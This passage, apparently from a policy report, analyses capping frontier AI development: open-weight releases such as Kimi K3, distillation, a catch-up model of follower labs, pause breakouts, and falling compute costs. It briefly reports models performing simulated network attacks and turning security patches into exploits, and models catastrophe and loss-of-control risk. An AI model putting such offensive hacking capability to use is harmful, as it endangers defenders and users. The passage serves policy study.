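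Companies can make distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning. A company could also sell its strongest model only to selected customers. That would slow followers, but it would also deny outsiders the AI services that might persuade them to join a cap.

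### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released the weights on July 27. The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model* reported that it was nearly twice the size of the next-largest open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cyber or biological skills. On Epoch's hard mathematics benchmark, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

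UK AISI and CAISI tested K3's hacking skills before Moonshot released the weights. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Until then, only four publicly released models, all closed, had completed it.

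In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. K3 revived the idea of restrictions. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials considered cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing as alternatives to an outright ban. A ban would have been very hard to enforce because, as *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) notes, American companies could simply download the weights.

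On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations published the industry letter, which opposed premature restrictions on open models. PPC Land reports 77 signatories by July 27. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined late and that Anthropic still had not signed. Critics, including Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

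Anthropic replied on July 27 that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals or a hostile army. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei added that the tests would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part.

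No ban followed. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that by November officials were considering a milder rule, which would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The rule would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen.

K3's developer released the model's weights only eleven days after announcing it. Officials in Washington were still discussing what to do, and the release could not be reversed. A body enforcing a cap would need to know about a model well before its developer announced it, and to have the power to delay the release.

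### Whether to allow open release under a cap

Open release has benefits, and some of them would matter more under a cap. If a few leaders kept the best permitted models private, they could charge what they liked and decide who used them. Open-weight models give customers an alternative, and the industry letter argues that they keep the gains from AI from concentrating in a few hands. Smaller states might also stay out of an agreement for fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off, but a supplier can't turn off an open-weight model that a government runs on its own machines. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, also needs access to the weights.

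The letter's argument about security is weaker. It says that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that open models let more people find and fix flaws. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* gives the example of Hugging Face, an AI platform that used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against a breach by OpenAI's systems. But Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can. Epoch's tests support this concern. GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each before users had received the updates.

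Biology may favor attackers even more. Amodei worries that a strong enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using common materials, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. In that case, giving everyone the same model wouldn't help defenders much.

The two sides are closer than the July dispute suggests. The letter acknowledges that nobody can recall released weights, and Anthropic accepts that most open models do good. They differ mainly on what should justify a restriction. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Anthropic wants tests before release. Waiting for evidence of harm can be sensible when a company can withdraw its product, but with open weights the evidence would arrive too late to prevent further use, so a test of dangerous abilities seems the better basis for a limit. Such a limit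 would also preserve most of the benefits of open models, because few startups or universities need a model that can design a virus.

Hacking is a harder case, because defenders use many of the same skills as attackers. One compromise would let defenders use a strong closed model for some months before anyone could release an equally strong open one. AISI describes the current lag between closed and open models as this kind of preparation time, though nobody planned it. If a cap stopped the leaders and let open-weight developers catch up, defenders would get no more preparation time after that, because no stronger closed model would follow.

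American policy currently puts more scrutiny on closed models, even though they are easier to withdraw than open ones. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk cover certain closed models but apparently not open ones.

### What could persuade an open-weight developer

Companies release weights for business reasons, and their policies change. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay in favor of open models in 2024, but Meta later moved toward closed ones. Alibaba has also shown signs of closing its best models, while Baidu moved toward open models after DeepSeek's success. Releasing weights helps a company that is behind win users and attention, but a company that has caught up may earn more by keeping its best model private. Some developers might therefore stop releasing weights for models near the ceiling even without a treaty.

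A limit on releasing weights costs a company less than a limit on building models, because the company can still sell access to the model on its own servers. But a company that accepts the limit alone may lose users to a rival that still gives its weights away. A minimum-participation threshold could help. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba could each agree to withhold weights only if the others and the main American open-weight developers did too.

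Z.ai has already accepted a brief limit voluntarily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The delay shows that a Chinese developer will consider dangerous abilities when planning a release and can arrange testing with outside partners. But a two-week wait was a small sacrifice. Because people can remove safeguards from open weights, adding them doesn't justify releasing a dangerous model, and a real ceiling would sometimes require a developer never to release one.

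The Chinese government would probably make the final decision. It has reasons to like open release, which earns prestige and makes foreign companies depend on Chinese technology. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted K3 to foreign readers two days after the model's launch. But criminals, terrorists and rival armies could also use an open-weight model against China. Beijing could accept a ban on releasing dangerous models more easily than a ban on building them, because the government could keep the models for itself. A ban on release would do nothing to limit a military race, however.

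The United States could offer access to its customers or its chips in return. Customer access is a weak inducement for a developer whose users download the model for free, although it matters more to one that sells hosted services. Chips are worth more to every developer. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports new rules in November restricting remote access to advanced American chips. Washington could offer to relax those rules for companies that submit their models to testing and keep the dangerous ones closed. It could cut off a company that broke the agreement, but by then the weights might be public.

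## How long capped leaders can stay ahead of uncapped followers

A follower that no offer persuades to join keeps working while the leaders wait at the cap. Most estimates put open-weight models three to seven months behind, but followers kept that pace while they could learn from ever better models, so the lag doesn't measure how long capped leaders would stay ahead. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that anyone planning a slowdown should ask how the gap would change if the leaders slowed down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to calculate that change.

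### Research and copying

In the model, a follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion, which covers everything it copies or learns from the leaders, closes a fixed share, d, of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G when the leaders stop, the follower's catch-up time in months is

ln(1 + dG/a) / d

where ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio dG/a compares what copying adds at the start with what research adds.

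A follower gains less from copying as it catches up, because there is less left to copy. If it closes a tenth of the gap each month, its monthly gain shrinks with the gap, to almost nothing when it is nearly level. At the ceiling the gap is zero, so only the follower's own research can take it further. A follower that did no research would keep approaching the ceiling without ever reaching it.

The formula fits gradual copying, such as distillation, better than theft, which could close the whole gap at once.

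### Two followers, each six months behind

Suppose two followers are six months behind the leaders and have been keeping pace with them. If one unit of capability is a month of the leaders' progress before the cap, each follower starts 6 units below the ceiling, advancing 1 unit a month. The copier gets 80 percent of its progress from diffusion, so a is 0.2 and d is 0.133. The innovator gets only 20 percent from diffusion, so a is 0.8 and d is 0.033.

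The copier needs about 12 months to catch up and the innovator about 6.7.

| Months after the leaders stop | Copier | Innovator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 below the ceiling | 6.0 below |
| 3 | 3.5 below | 3.1 below |
| 6 | 1.9 below | 0.6 below |
| 9 | 0.8 below | 1.8 above |
| 12 | Level | 4.2 above |
| 18 | 1.2 above | 9.0 above |

After six months, the copier has slowed to less than half its original speed. Once it passes the ceiling, it takes five months to gain one unit, while the innovator takes about five weeks. Before the leaders stopped, nobody could have used a ranking of models to tell the two apart.

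If several followers are equally far behind, the leaders can wait only until the one with the strongest research of its own catches up. The starting distance also matters. An innovator that started 12 units behind would need 12.2 months to reach the ceiling, about as long as the copier, but would then rise past that level four times as fast.

### How much of their progress followers copy

The 12 months is an assumption Gan took from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimated the American lead over China at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan used the formula to calculate how much of the follower's progress would have to come from copying for both estimates to hold. The share was 94 percent with a lead of four months, 80 percent with six months and 58 percent with eight months.

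Nobody has measured how much of the followers' progress derives from the leaders' models. *America First*, a commentary written after the release of Kimi K3, argues that if Chinese developers depend on American models, slowing American progress might slow everyone's, without a treaty. It calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of American models. The answer could nearly double or halve the time gained from a cap, so this would be worth measuring.

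Gan's main version probably underrates the follower's research. It covers a future period in which AI speeds up AI research, and it assumes that quadrupling a developer's compute doubles the speed of its research. The follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace, which on that assumption corresponds to 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Several Chinese developers are short of compute, but their shortage is hardly that severe. On the same assumption, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research at about 32 percent of the leader's pace. Gan calculates catch-up times of 9.1 months for a follower at 27 percent and 7.6 months for one at 42 percent, both starting six months behind. A follower with a tenth of the compute would therefore need eight or nine months to catch up, rather than twelve.

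A follower might need even less if it used its chips well. Epoch AI notes that a shortage of compute pushes developers to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a leader loses more when an experiment fails in a very large training run. DeepSeek's methods for attention and reinforcement learning that use less compute came out of this kind of work.

Recent evidence, however, suggests that American models have pulled ahead again. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), says that American companies are reducing diffusion and forcing followers to rely more on their own models, data and training methods. In early December, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag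 may reach nine months.

If followers fall further behind when copying gets harder, they were probably copying a lot. But chip controls were also holding them back at the time. The index had also changed its tests in late October, and the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. 祁 thinks the new tests show a gap that the old ones missed. If so, the followers may have been further behind all along.

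### Slowing the followers down

In Gan's main version, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, because the follower has to rely more on its own slow research. The time doesn't double, partly because that research speeds up as the follower's compute grows. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, gives a catch-up time of 13.5 months.

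The simple formula shows that the better measure depends on the follower:

| | Copier's catch-up time | Innovator's catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 12.1 months | 6.7 months |
| Diffusion halved | 16.5 months | 7.1 months |
| Own research halved | 16.5 months | 12.2 months |

Protecting models from distillation and theft would slow followers that copy the leaders, but it would hardly delay those that innovate on their own. Chip controls would delay both, so they seem the safer choice for leaders who don't know which kind of rival they face. They are harder to arrange, though, because they require other parties' consent, which a company doesn't need to guard its own models.

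The timing of security measures also matters. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies should stop making it easier for China to catch up. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic expects closing loopholes in chip controls and cracking down on distillation to produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower figure is at least possible under the formula, because halving diffusion would eventually double a six-month lead to 12 months if the leaders kept going at full speed.

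The lead would take years to double, but even one year would help. If the leaders halved diffusion a year before stopping, the copier would be 9.3 units behind when they stopped and would need 21 months to catch up, compared with 16.5 months if they waited until the day they stopped. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests that slowing capability research while rushing to improve security could give the United States a larger lead later, because states can probably steal from American companies today.

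### When a leader's caution raises the total risk

Gan also estimates the chance of a catastrophe while AI advances from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed covers this range in 18 months. Danger comes both from having a powerful model and from training a stronger one, and safety research reduces both. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the range, which a leader at full speed crosses in the last three months.

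The percentages below are for a follower that starts six months behind, races throughout and learns about safety half as fast as the leader would at full speed. Like the results of Gan's model of competing labs, they illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

| What the leader does | Catastrophe, if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe, if both continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
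| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Obeys a monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Does research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Gives 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |

Under the monthly limit on risk, the leader slows down and moves compute into safety research whenever the danger in a month would exceed the limit. This looks sensible for a leader with no rivals. It cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent when the calculation excludes the follower.

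If the follower races, the same limit raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The limit slows the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most powerful. This lets the follower almost catch up, so for months there are two very dangerous programs instead of one. When both race at full speed, the leader contributes 67 percentage points of the risk and the follower 13. Under the limit, the leader contributes 49 points and the follower 47.

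The AI Futures Project prefers limits that take effect late, because the danger is greatest then and stronger models can help more with safety research. That seems right for a limit everyone obeys, but Gan's result suggests that it can be wrong for a leader with an unrestrained rival. In Gan's model, a fixed division of compute does better because it spreads the delay more evenly and supports more safety research throughout. The AI Futures Project partly concedes the point, saying that more time at lower capability levels might be better if companies can't prevent theft and distillation.

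### What a pause of one year achieves

The pause has the lowest figure in the first column of the table, but in the second column it is only five points below a full-speed race. During the pause, the leader moves its research compute into safety work. A year of safety research, even at the leader's racing rate, cuts the danger at every later level by nearly two-thirds. The leader's total compute also quadruples during the year, so it can advance quickly when it restarts.

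The 29 percent depends on Gan's assumption that the leader gets there first and then somehow ends the danger from the follower, for example by a defensive intervention. If the leader can't do this, the follower completes its own dangerous climb with much weaker safety knowledge, and the total is 94 percent. The leader's year of safety work therefore does little good unless the follower uses the results or stops.

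It would help if the follower learned more about safety. The 94 percent would fall to 62 percent if the follower did safety research as fast as the leader normally does, and to 47 percent if it kept its slower program but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress. So capped leaders have good reason to share their safety research, even with rivals that refuse the cap, as long as it doesn't also make models more capable.

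The pause is also hard to extend, because after 12 months the follower has caught up with the leader. If both countries paused, they could wait longer. Gan's figure for two years is 7 percent if the first to finish ends the danger and 79 percent if it doesn't.

Both columns describe temporary caps. If the leaders never resume development, the follower finishes first, and the world depends on whatever safety measures the follower has developed.

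### More than one follower

Gan's model has one follower. A reasonable way to extend it to several is to calculate each follower's catch-up time and use the shortest. Adding ten weak copiers then doesn't change how long the leader stays ahead, but adding one innovator can nearly halve it.

The leaders may not know which followers are innovators. If each follower independently had a 10 percent chance of being one, a group of ten would have a 65 percent chance of including at least one. A cap designed around the typical follower would therefore probably last less time than expected.

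The followers also affect each other once one of them passes the ceiling. In the example, the innovator passes it after 6.7 months, when the copier is still 1.6 units below. If the innovator released its weights then, the copier would reach the ceiling more than five months earlier. It could also keep copying the innovator beyond the ceiling, so its speed there would rise from 0.2 units a month toward the innovator's 0.8. If the innovator kept releasing weights, every developer able to run them could stay close behind.

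As long as no developer has exceeded the cap, followers can't exceed it by copying others. One determined innovator can therefore enable many previously harmless followers to exceed it too. Releasing the model's weights would help them most, but selling access might be enough, since customers could distill the model.

*Drivers of large language model diffusion* finds that, until May 2022, developers mostly obtained the weights of models like OpenAI's GPT-3 through their own incremental research. Then Meta released OPT-175B, and the main route became for one developer to replicate such a model and publish the weights openly.

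The capped leaders could copy the innovator too, and they would have far more compute. In Gan's main version, a follower that races through a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the end of the range first, in month 39.6. A government that cares only about finishing first could tolerate being passed for a while. But finishing first is little comfort if the danger is loss of control, because the first system above the ceiling could cause the harm.

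### Fixed, rising and conditional ceilings

With a fixed ceiling, the leaders stay where they are whatever the followers do. Inspectors have only one level to check, and nobody can claim that a rival's progress excuses a breach. But on the numbers above, the copier catches up with the leaders after a year, and the innovator does so in less than seven months. After that, the cap restrains only the developers that were willing to accept it. A fixed ceiling makes most sense if the leaders need a limited time for a particular task, such as securing their weights, or if the ceiling is so high that no outsider can get near it for years.

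A rising ceiling would stay a set margin above the best outsider. Gan shows that a leader is never overtaken if it advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. In Gan's main version, the leader can stay ahead by putting just under 1 percent of its compute into capability research, compared with 50 percent in a race.

A rising ceiling also gives the follower more to copy, and this lets it force the ceiling up again. If the margin is M, the formula implies that both sides settle at a speed of a + dM:

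| Margin above the best outsider | Speed if it is the copier | Speed if it is the innovator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 100% of the former pace | 100% |
| 3 units | 60% | 90% |
| 1.5 units | 40% | 85% |
| None | 20% | 80% |

If the follower is a copier, a rising ceiling slows AI progress considerably. With a margin of 3 units, the leaders would wait almost four months for the copier to come within 3 units of them, then move at 60 percent of their old speed. Including the wait, they would need 24 months to make what was once a year's progress. The added 12 months are about what Amodei hopes to gain from a slowdown. If the follower is an innovator, the same progress would take 16.5 months, a much smaller gain for the effort of negotiating a treaty.

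A rising ceiling would give a party that wanted to move faster a reason to help an outsider advance, for instance by releasing a strong open-weight model, and then use the outsider's progress to justify raising the ceiling. The parties would also have to measure the best outsider's secret models as well as its public ones. And if the original ceiling marked the point where systems become uncontrollable, the leaders would eventually cross it. A rising ceiling is better suited to military and commercial fears, because there the parties mainly want to avoid falling behind.

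A release clause keeps the cap fixed but lets the parties resume development if a rival comes too close. The AI Futures Project proposes something like this for the United States acting alone. Under its proposal, American companies could speed up again if China were about to take the lead, and the government could allow more risk if China accelerated. Such a clause might make a cap easier to accept for people who share Amodei's view that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

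The trigger for resuming should depend on how fast an outsider advances by its own research, as well as on the visible gap. Suppose the parties may resume when an outsider is 3 units below the ceiling. The copier would then be 8.2 months from the ceiling and the innovator only 3.5. If the parties needed three months to confirm the outsider's progress and two more to restart, they would restart before the copier reached the ceiling, but after the innovator did.

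| Design | Against the copier | Against the innovator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | Outsider level after 12.1 months | Level after 6.7 months | The parties cannot respond |
| Rising ceiling, margin of 3 units | Progress at 60% of the former pace | Progress at 90% | The ceiling may rise past the danger point |
| Release at a gap of 3 units | 8.2 months' warning | 3.5 months' warning | The parties must detect the approach early |

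Resuming development could itself be dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that a long international pause would build up "dry tinder", meaning compute that could drive very fast progress once the agreement ended. A safer clause would let the parties advance only far enough to restore their margin, and would require new evidence about the rival for each further step. An independent body would have to judge that evidence, because the party most eager to resume has the most reason to exaggerate the threat.

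A release clause may also deter outsiders, who gain less from approaching the ceiling if the leaders will respond, but only if they believe the leaders will do so. In Gan's analysis of a two-country pause, a country restarts only if recovering its strategic position is worth the extra danger. Under the model's own figures, which give a race from the start an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

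### Warning time shrinks during a pause

A follower that joins the cap can secretly break out later, so a release clause has to cover that case too. While both sides pause, the gap between them stays the same but their compute keeps growing, so the later a follower cheats, the less time it then needs to reach the leader's level. In Gan's main version, this takes 12 months if the follower breaks out at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two.

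An inspection system that takes ten months to uncover a secret program would be good enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later. The parties would have to promise faster detection each year, limit the growth of compute, or plan an earlier restart.

Faster detection costs money, and each country will pay only up to what it gains from the agreement. With the values and monitoring costs Gan chose, the two countries can sustain the pause until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start. If the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify that it does, the pause can last until about month 25, because a safer agreement is worth more to both sides.

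A breakout takes less time when rivals are more evenly matched. At the start of a pause, a follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute could break out in 4.4 months. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, no agreement with such a follower would hold, though one could start if monitoring cost half as much. Additional parties would presumably make this harder, because inspectors would have to watch each country capable of a breakout, and inspect all of them as often as the one with the strongest research required.

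Gan's dates depend on invented national values, so they don't predict how long a real treaty would last. Still, the five-year pause intended in Plan A would probably need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or a limit on compute growth, to last that long.

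## Small developers and the falling cost of exceeding the ceiling

The parties have to persuade, restrain or outpace every developer that can exceed the ceiling. The number of developers that can do so depends mostly on how much compute it takes. If the compute costs a billion dollars, only some states and a few companies can afford it, and more can as the cost falls.

The table below gives rough prices, assuming that an H100 chip runs at half its peak speed and rents for $2 an hour, and that training lasts 100 days.

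| Compute needed to pass | H100 chips | Rent | Who could probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 230,000 | $1.1 billion | Some states and the richest companies |
| 10^26 FLOP | 23,000 | $110 million | Many states and large companies |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,300 | $11 million | Well-funded startups |
| 10^24 FLOP | 230 | $1.1 million | University departments, small firms |
| 10^23 FLOP | 23 | $110,000 | Small groups and some individuals |

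These prices exclude staff, data and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final training run, but they look about right for the run itself. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, took an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That would cost $40 million at these prices, and Amodei has said it cost a few tens of millions.

### How many developers have come this far

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest run in its data, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

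Some of the best recent models apparently took less compute to train. In early December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on the company's training progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied in a comment that the statement covers most of this year's Claude models but not necessarily all, so the strongest, Fable, may have used more. Nesov guesses about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If that's right, Fable still took less compute than Grok 4 did a year earlier.

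By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. They came from 12 developers, including the French startup Mistral, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Another 22 models might have qualified. Only two on the list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, had a specific estimate above 10^26 FLOP. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

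Model counts become unreliable further below the frontier. Epoch AI warns that at 10^23 FLOP, for example, the true number of models could easily be four times its projection.

Counts of models also miss the organizations that could train one but haven't. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The total supply has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center could repeat that run more than 20 times a month.

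### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers call the fall in the compute needed for a fixed ability "algorithmic progress", although better training data probably accounts for much of it. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall, which halves the compute needed about every eight months. That is an older estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with two figures from 2025, Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and an estimate of threefold from *The Price of Progress*. That study used the price of running open models at a given test score and removed the effect of cheaper chips, so its figure matches the older one but measures something slightly different.

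Newer estimates that include the later stages of training show faster algorithmic progress. In February 2026, Epoch AI published a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. The estimates that Epoch AI collected for the first stage of training alone range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, so no single number deserves much confidence.

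Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher's figure is for catching up to a level someone else has already reached, and a developer doing that can use distillation. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. The first developer past the ceiling has no model at that level to distill, so the fastest rates probably don't apply to it, though they may well apply to those that come after it.

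Small developers may also gain less from new methods than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. One of them, the switch to the transformer, cut the necessary compute 6.3-fold in a tiny run of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold in one thirty times larger. If most progress works like this, a limit on large runs would also reduce the gains from new methods. The evidence is thin, however, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the study extrapolated to 10^23.

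Progress also seems to have sped up this year. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. More compute could explain some of the speedup, so the figure isn't a direct measure of better methods.

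### What this does to a fixed limit

Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and the requirement halves every eight months. In two years it would halve three times, to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. Renting the chips for the training run would then cost about $14 million instead of $110 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

Now suppose a treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP. At signing, the limit is a hundred times below the danger. How long it stays below depends on which estimate is right:

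| Yearly fall in the requirement | Requirement after two years | Time until a legal run is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (half every eight months) | 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.4 years |
| 10-fold | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.1 years |

To keep the original margin, the parties would have to lower the limit as fast as the requirement falls. Even at the slowest of these rates, a limit of 10^24 would fall to 1.25 × 10^23 after two years and 1.6 × 10^22 after four. The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft leaves unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to two and then to a quarter of one, roughly equivalent to a top gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

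Released weights let small developers exceed the ceiling sooner. If a public model is just below the ceiling, and the remaining training takes a tenth of the compute of a full run, the compute needed to exceed the ceiling falls tenfold on the day of release. If that requirement otherwise halves every eight months, the same reduction would take about 27 months.

Small developers' resources also grow as methods improve. A developer with a thousandth of the compute needed to exceed the ceiling would take 6.6 years to become able to exceed it through better methods alone. If its compute also grew as fast as the world's supply, it would take about three years.

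### Training over the internet

Developers usually train a large model in one place, or in a few places with very fast links, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data, so machines in different cities or countries can train one model. *The Closing Window* points out that both frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing improvements.

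Training runs distributed over the internet are still small. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model from another group, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took 5 × 10^23 FLOP by the same rule. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, but about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

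Training over the internet is a small worry for a ceiling near today's frontier, but a much more immediate one for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because Covenant-72B was trained this way and reached about half that amount. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centers, and this is one of their reasons for tracking chips instead of looking for large buildings.

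### What the controls would cost everyone else

Koopmanschap and Barten found in July 2026 that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, detecting hidden computing capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail. Most proposals therefore try to register chips early or keep the compute requirement from falling.

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A high limit affects almost no one at first. But if the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, the parties would have to lower a limit from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP within seven years, and each cut would make some previously legal work illegal. Academic researchers would be affected early. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, or about $11,000 of rented compute, so a graduate student's project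 could need a permit. The draft exempts narrow systems such as self-driving cars, though officials would have to decide what counts as narrow.

Pachocki suggests basing common limits partly on pretraining loss. Cheaper training methods wouldn't erode such a limit, because loss measures the model rather than the computing used to train it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss also wouldn't restrain a small developer that never reports its model's loss.

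*The Closing Window* recommends that new AI chips work only if they prove their location. Scher and Thiergart think chips could do this by revealing only their approximate location, which would be less intrusive. Still, an honest owner would lose the use of an expensive machine whenever the mechanism failed. Under the draft treaty, a laboratory with more than 16 H100s would also have to move them into a monitored facility. Scher and Thiergart also like the idea of limiting how fast data can enter and leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still be used to answer users' questions but would not be useful in a large training run. Scientists whose permitted work needs a larger group would have to apply for an exception.

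Governments could limit sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer them toward rented computing, which would keep the chips in a few large data centers. Providers would have to check who their customers are and report large jobs. Many small users already rent, and they might notice little change beyond an identity check. Renting would be harder for a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines, or for researchers in a country that the provider's government might one day cut off. Small cloud companies would have to do the same paperwork as Amazon with far fewer staff.

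Chip controls would only work temporarily if methods keep improving, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also bans some research. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programs to cover. In the training runs the treaty allows, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods.

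Restricting research into cheaper training methods would probably do more than any other measure to preserve a low limit. If it halved the rate of progress, the 4.4 years in the table would become nearly nine. It would also be the hardest measure on researchers, who would lose the freedom to publish and, in some cases, to work on their subject. Ordinary users would lose out too, because methods that make dangerous models cheaper to train often do the same for harmless ones. Restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

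Plan A would leave research open instead. As backslashN reads it, the plan relies on monitoring every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of the results. If frontier models now take less than 10^26 FLOP, there are more such clusters than the plan assumed. Another commenter on the post concludes that, in that case, the pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take, which nobody knows yet.

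### Whether the leaders could defend against latecomers

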